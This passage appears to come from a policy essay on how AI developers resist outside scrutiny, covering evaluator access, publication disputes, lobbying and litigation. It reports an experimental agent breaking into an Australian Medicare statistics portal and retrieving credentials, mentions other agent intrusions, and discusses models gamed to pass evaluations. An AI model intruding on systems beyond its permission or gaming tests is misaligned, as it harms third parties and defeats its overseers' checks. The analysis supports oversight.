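Testing a random sample of the models below the threshold would be more useful. Suppose 20 models are above the threshold and 200 are below it. The agency tests all 20 of the larger models and finds 10 dangerous ones, then tests 20 randomly chosen smaller models and finds one. This suggests that about 10 of the 200 smaller models are dangerous, so the threshold misses about half of the dangerous models. The estimate would be very rough. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anything from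 one to about 50, so the agency would want a larger sample before moving the threshold.

The agency would have to use the same tests on both sides of the line, with similar time and computing power. It should deliberately include some distilled models and models with extensive later training, because a small random sample might contain none of them. Incident reports would also help if they included the training compute of each model involved. But developers of smaller models may have no duty to report, so a lack of reports from them would be weak evidence that no incidents had occurred.

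Each year, governments could also publish the lowest training compute at which evaluators found a given dangerous ability. If the figure fell from 8 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would already be too high, and one of 10²⁵ would probably need to be lowered soon. A cluster of new models just below a threshold would be another warning, because developers might be designing their training runs to avoid the law.

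## How companies resist outside scrutiny

A developer that clearly falls under a law can still make an inspection less informative. It can refuse or limit access, report problems late, prepare for the test, or try to change the law. Much of this is legal, and companies often have good reasons for it, so a company that objects to outside scrutiny isn't necessarily hiding something.

### Telling an objection from obstruction

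Developers worry that someone will steal a model's weights, or that an evaluator will take trade secrets to a competitor or leak instructions for misusing the model. They don't want to repeat the same tests for a dozen governments. They also complain, sometimes with reason, that they can't tell what the rules are. When the White House kept its framework for voluntary reviews private in August 2026, people in the industry feared that unbriefed companies would not take part because they knew too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

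One way to test a company's security objection to outside access is to offer a secure alternative that would let the evaluator answer the same question. Suppose an evaluator wants a copy of a model's weights to search for a backdoor, and the developer fears theft. The evaluator offers to work on the developer's computers, in a locked room at its offices. If the developer agrees, its objection was about theft. If it refuses and suggests nothing else, theft was probably not the only reason.

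If a developer offers an alternative to the access an auditor requested, it has to let the auditor answer the same question. In the fairness audits that Goyal and colleagues simulated, extra data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals, so a developer could reasonably offer more queries instead. More queries would be useless to an auditor trying to detect falsified responses, who needs to see more than the model's predictions.

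A company can also accept an alternative in principle and then spend months negotiating the details, and an evaluator can propose an alternative that really is unsafe. The test therefore works best with a deadline and an independent person to settle disputes.

### Refusing or delaying access

In spring 2024, while Britain's institute was still waiting for some developers' models, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, openly defended the company's position. He told Politico that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. But the American institute did not sign its first testing agreements until that August, so the alternative Meta pointed to barely existed at the time. Avoiding duplicate tests is a reasonable aim, and governments would achieve it by sharing one good evaluation.

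Companies can also deter researchers who never ask for special access. In March 2024 more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney. They said rules meant to stop criminals from abusing AI systems also discouraged safety research, because researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued, according to Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*. They asked for a "safe harbour", a promise that companies would not punish good-faith testing. A company worried about criminals could make this promise and still require researchers to register first.

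Delay can happen even when a company has invited the evaluators in. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research planned to investigate the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI for two days but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, and nothing in the report suggests that it left the transcripts out on purpose. But less experienced investigators might not have noticed the gaps.

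### The dispute over what reviews may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the private negotiations. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

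Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

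The two companies were therefore defending different powers. A right of approval lets a company block a conclusion it dislikes, while a right to redact lets it remove particular facts. Redaction can still hide how risky a model is, because the facts that show the risk may be ones the company considers secret. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model hides its mistakes because of how its developer trained it, and the training method is a trade secret. Readers of the public version could learn that the model hides mistakes but not why, so they could not judge whether the developer's fix was likely to work.

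The companies also worried about the evaluators themselves, who after months inside one developer would know things its competitors would pay for. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work, and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The employees watching would learn what the evaluators suspected, and other staff might say less in front of those colleagues. The restriction on working elsewhere looks reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole evaluation firms, each would depend on a single developer for this kind of work, as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron.

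Some contracts already limit what evaluators can publish. Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in technology companies' contracts, and their effect depends on what counts as confidential. A definition that covers everything an evaluator learns on the job would include the evaluator's findings.

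An evaluator may also hold back when no contract clause requires it. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that their judgement in drafting and redacting the report was influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They may have been right to consider this, since developers might not have allowed another such investigation after a harsher report. Evaluators face this pressure because they have no legal right to investigate.

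The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes a way to distinguish companies that want to protect secrets from those that want to control an evaluator's conclusions. Companies could correct errors and point out information that would create a credible security risk. An independent reviewer with security expertise would then decide what to leave out of the public version, which would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. The reviewer's remit might also need to cover trade secrets. A developer that only wants to protect its secrets should be able to accept this arrangement, so one that insists on approving the conclusions has another motive.

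In November, OpenAI announced terms for four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose which staff it can talk to. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. Transluce will have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

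The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the article is openly hostile. OpenAI presents the assessments as collaborations that could lead to stronger shared standards, and it deserves some credit for letting the limits on the assessors become public. Security and intellectual property are good reasons to withhold some documents, but weaker reasons for OpenAI to choose the interviewees, since an assessor can sign a confidentiality agreement and then speak to anyone.

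Employees have faced similar restrictions. On 4 June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to act on them. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* adds that they considered whistleblower laws inadequate, because these protect people who report illegal acts and many AI risks break no law. OpenAI had already told former employees in May that it would not enforce agreements forbidding them to criticise it. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily. They were willing to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body before speaking to the press, once there was a proper way to do so.

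### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. It was running on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release and that lacked the safeguards of its public products. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system.

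OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old training records after the Hugging Face attack. Emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament in November show what happened next, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events in order.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
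| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where members of the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email, about a day and a half after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days after recording the incident to tell the agency. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI could have raised the incident at that meeting, but it is not publicly known whether Altman knew of the intrusion by then.

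On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the framework puts incidents affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track". Criminals could use the same flaw before the victim repairs it, which is a good reason to delay a public announcement but also a reason to tell the victim quickly.

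The email seems to have been incomplete. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials (passwords and similar means of getting into a system). But in its public account of 28 September, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more after sending the email, but if so, waiting a month had not produced an accurate account.

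Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected "much sooner". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why OpenAI had not gone to ministers, he said staff had seen it as a technical matter and wanted to contact "the technical counterparties". Altman declined to attend the hearing.

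Poor judgement explains these facts at least as well as concealment does. A company determined to hide the intrusion could have said nothing, and no law specifically required it to report such an incident. Marles also said the damage was minor. But wanting more facts did not justify the delay, because OpenAI could have sent a short private warning at once and filled in the details later. It now says it will do this, and it told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours.

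The government was slow too. Its staff checked the inbox once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The tabled messages also show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to, a sign that governments, like companies, have an interest in controlling bad news.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she added that the companies sometimes don't know what their AI agents are doing. A late report can therefore reflect weak monitoring as well as reluctance.

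### Passing the test without meeting its purpose

A company that prepares for a test can seem fully cooperative. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested. It tracked steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and switched on the full pollution controls when these matched a laboratory run. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

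Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

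Regulators had access to the cars that Volkswagen rigged to pass emissions tests, since they could have bought one from any dealer. But they tested the cars under conditions that Volkswagen could predict. The EU later made cheating harder by adding emissions tests on public roads, which measured cars in something closer to normal use.

In a milder case in AI, Meta promoted its new model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. The ranking belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download later ranked far lower. Meta said it often experiments with custom variants, and it denied training its models on test questions. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected, and it changed the policy.

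Meta labelled the version "experimental" in its announcement, whereas Volkswagen hid its software. LMArena also measures popularity rather than safety. But an evaluator who tests one version of a model and approves another can miss a dangerous ability in the same way. A developer could also train a model to refuse the exact questions in a published safety test while still answering slightly different ones. Evaluators can guard against both problems by keeping some questions secret, confirming that they have the version customers will use, and comparing the model's test results with records of its ordinary use.

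### Lobbying and campaign spending

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, would have regulated models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire independent auditors every year. The state could have sued developers whose models caused catastrophic harm.

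Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. In August 2024, OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that would limit most enforcement to cases where harm had already occurred. After Wiener made many of these changes, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

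Nobody can show that lobbying caused Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and his argument against the bill was serious. But a year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead of compulsory audits.

Washington's failure to regulate AI weakens the argument that it should do so instead of the states. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies which voluntarily worked with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said developers could not follow 50 different sets of rules. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision, after opposition from Amodei and from state officials of both parties. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hatheway (2026) argues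 in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that such policies let companies that are racing to sell products decide for themselves whether those products are safe.

A national law could reasonably replace the state laws and would spare companies duplicate audits. Under the secure-alternative test, a company that objects only to having many rules should accept a single national rule as strict as the state rules it replaces. If a company wants states to stop before Congress has passed anything, it is asking for a period with fewer rules.

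The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group set up in August 2025, announced more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An early target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. The group says it wants one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies on both sides can therefore influence who writes the rules, which raises the risk of regulatory capture even when those companies want stricter rules.

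Promises of investment can work similarly. Australian security agencies want developers to train models in the country so the government can gain "access and influence", according to Information Age. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that encouraging such investment would require changes to copyright law. A government that hopes to gain access this way has a reason not to upset the companies that might provide it.

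### Lawsuits, subpoenas and withheld products

A lawsuit can delay a law or make its supporters more cautious. In December 2025 xAI sued California to block a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. A company is entitled to have a court decide such claims, and the ruling makes the law clearer for everyone. A fair test of the company's motive would be whether it would give the same information to a regulator in confidence.

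Companies can pressure critics directly with subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered one from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small non-profit campaigning for SB 53, a California AI safety bill. According to Calvin, it demanded his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, so the company had asked who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved.

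A question about Musk's money was relevant to the lawsuit. Messages about a state safety bill were much less relevant, and OpenAI could have asked only for a list of donors. Whatever OpenAI intended, a large demand for documents costs a small charity far more to answer than it costs OpenAI to send.

A developer can also keep a product out of a country. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next image-capable Llama model from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its complaint mainly concerned data protection rules, which also account for most of the delayed European releases that GovAI counted. If clear written guidance from regulators would have changed Meta's mind, the problem was legal uncertainty; otherwise, Meta objected to the rule itself, which it was free to do. Withholding a product becomes a form of pressure when a company uses it to bargain over a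 law it could already comply with.

### What the companies' proposals leave out

Developers have also asked for binding rules. At the Sydney hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report AI incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* adds that Kwon supported tighter safety regulation in other countries too. Anthropic has gone further and drafted a federal bill that would make outside evaluation compulsory. Such rules would place real burdens on the companies, so their support is hard to explain if they simply want to avoid scrutiny.

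A duty to report does not give officials the right to inspect the systems themselves. OpenAI said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. That is sensible for a voluntary review, but in a compulsory one it would let a company exclude the most important questions by refusing to agree. Anthropic's bill would override some state rules on outside evaluation and allow the government to block a model only in extreme cases.

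A company that supports a rule may also prefer the version it finds easiest to follow. Anthropic's Dave Orr told the inquiry that his company would report an incident "within a matter of days, or sooner". A legislator could ask both companies whether they would accept that as a deadline, with a fine for missing it, and let inspectors read their logs to check. Their answers would be more informative than general support for regulation.

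### Matching the remedy to the resistance

No single power deals with every form of resistance, and some remedies would do harm if legislators used them for the wrong problem.

| Form of resistance | Remedy that fits | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or delaying access | A duty to give access by a fixed date, with fines or a pause in sales for refusal | Settle a conflict with the company's own government |
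| Restrictive terms | Minimum rights for evaluators that no contract can remove | Stop evaluators from holding back to keep a client |
| Late or partial disclosure | A reporting deadline that starts when the company first detects an incident | Reveal what the company never noticed |
| Preparing for the test | Surprise tests of the version in use, with some questions kept secret | Stop a model from recognising the test by itself |
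| Lobbying and campaign spending | Public records of meetings, donations and proposed amendments | Prevent companies from arguing their case |
| Lawsuits and subpoenas | Legal protection for good-faith research, and courts that narrow excessive demands | Take away a company's right to sue |
| Withholding products | Clear guidance, and tests that several governments accept | Force a company to sell |

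Reporting deadlines need careful drafting. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of detection, and the period had begun on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to warn the government by 15 August, 26 days before it sent the email. If the period had begun only once OpenAI had confirmed the facts, the company could have argued that it was still investigating. The definition of an incident also matters. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the law covers only a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

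Australia's plans could address several of these problems. The government accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare incident, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that a company could commit this offence if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The proposed standards would require security controls both during development and after release, according to iTnews, so they could apply to an internal model like the one that entered the portal. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review does not itself create a reporting duty.

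A criminal offence could also make companies less willing to investigate themselves, because a thorough search might produce the evidence for a prosecution. The government expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, which would help, but not if a company never searches. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because it chose to search its old records after the Hugging Face incident. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and it had warned more than 100 organisations. A law that required only prompt reporting would not have made OpenAI start that search. Legislators could require such a search whenever a company learns that its agents have broken into somebody else's system.
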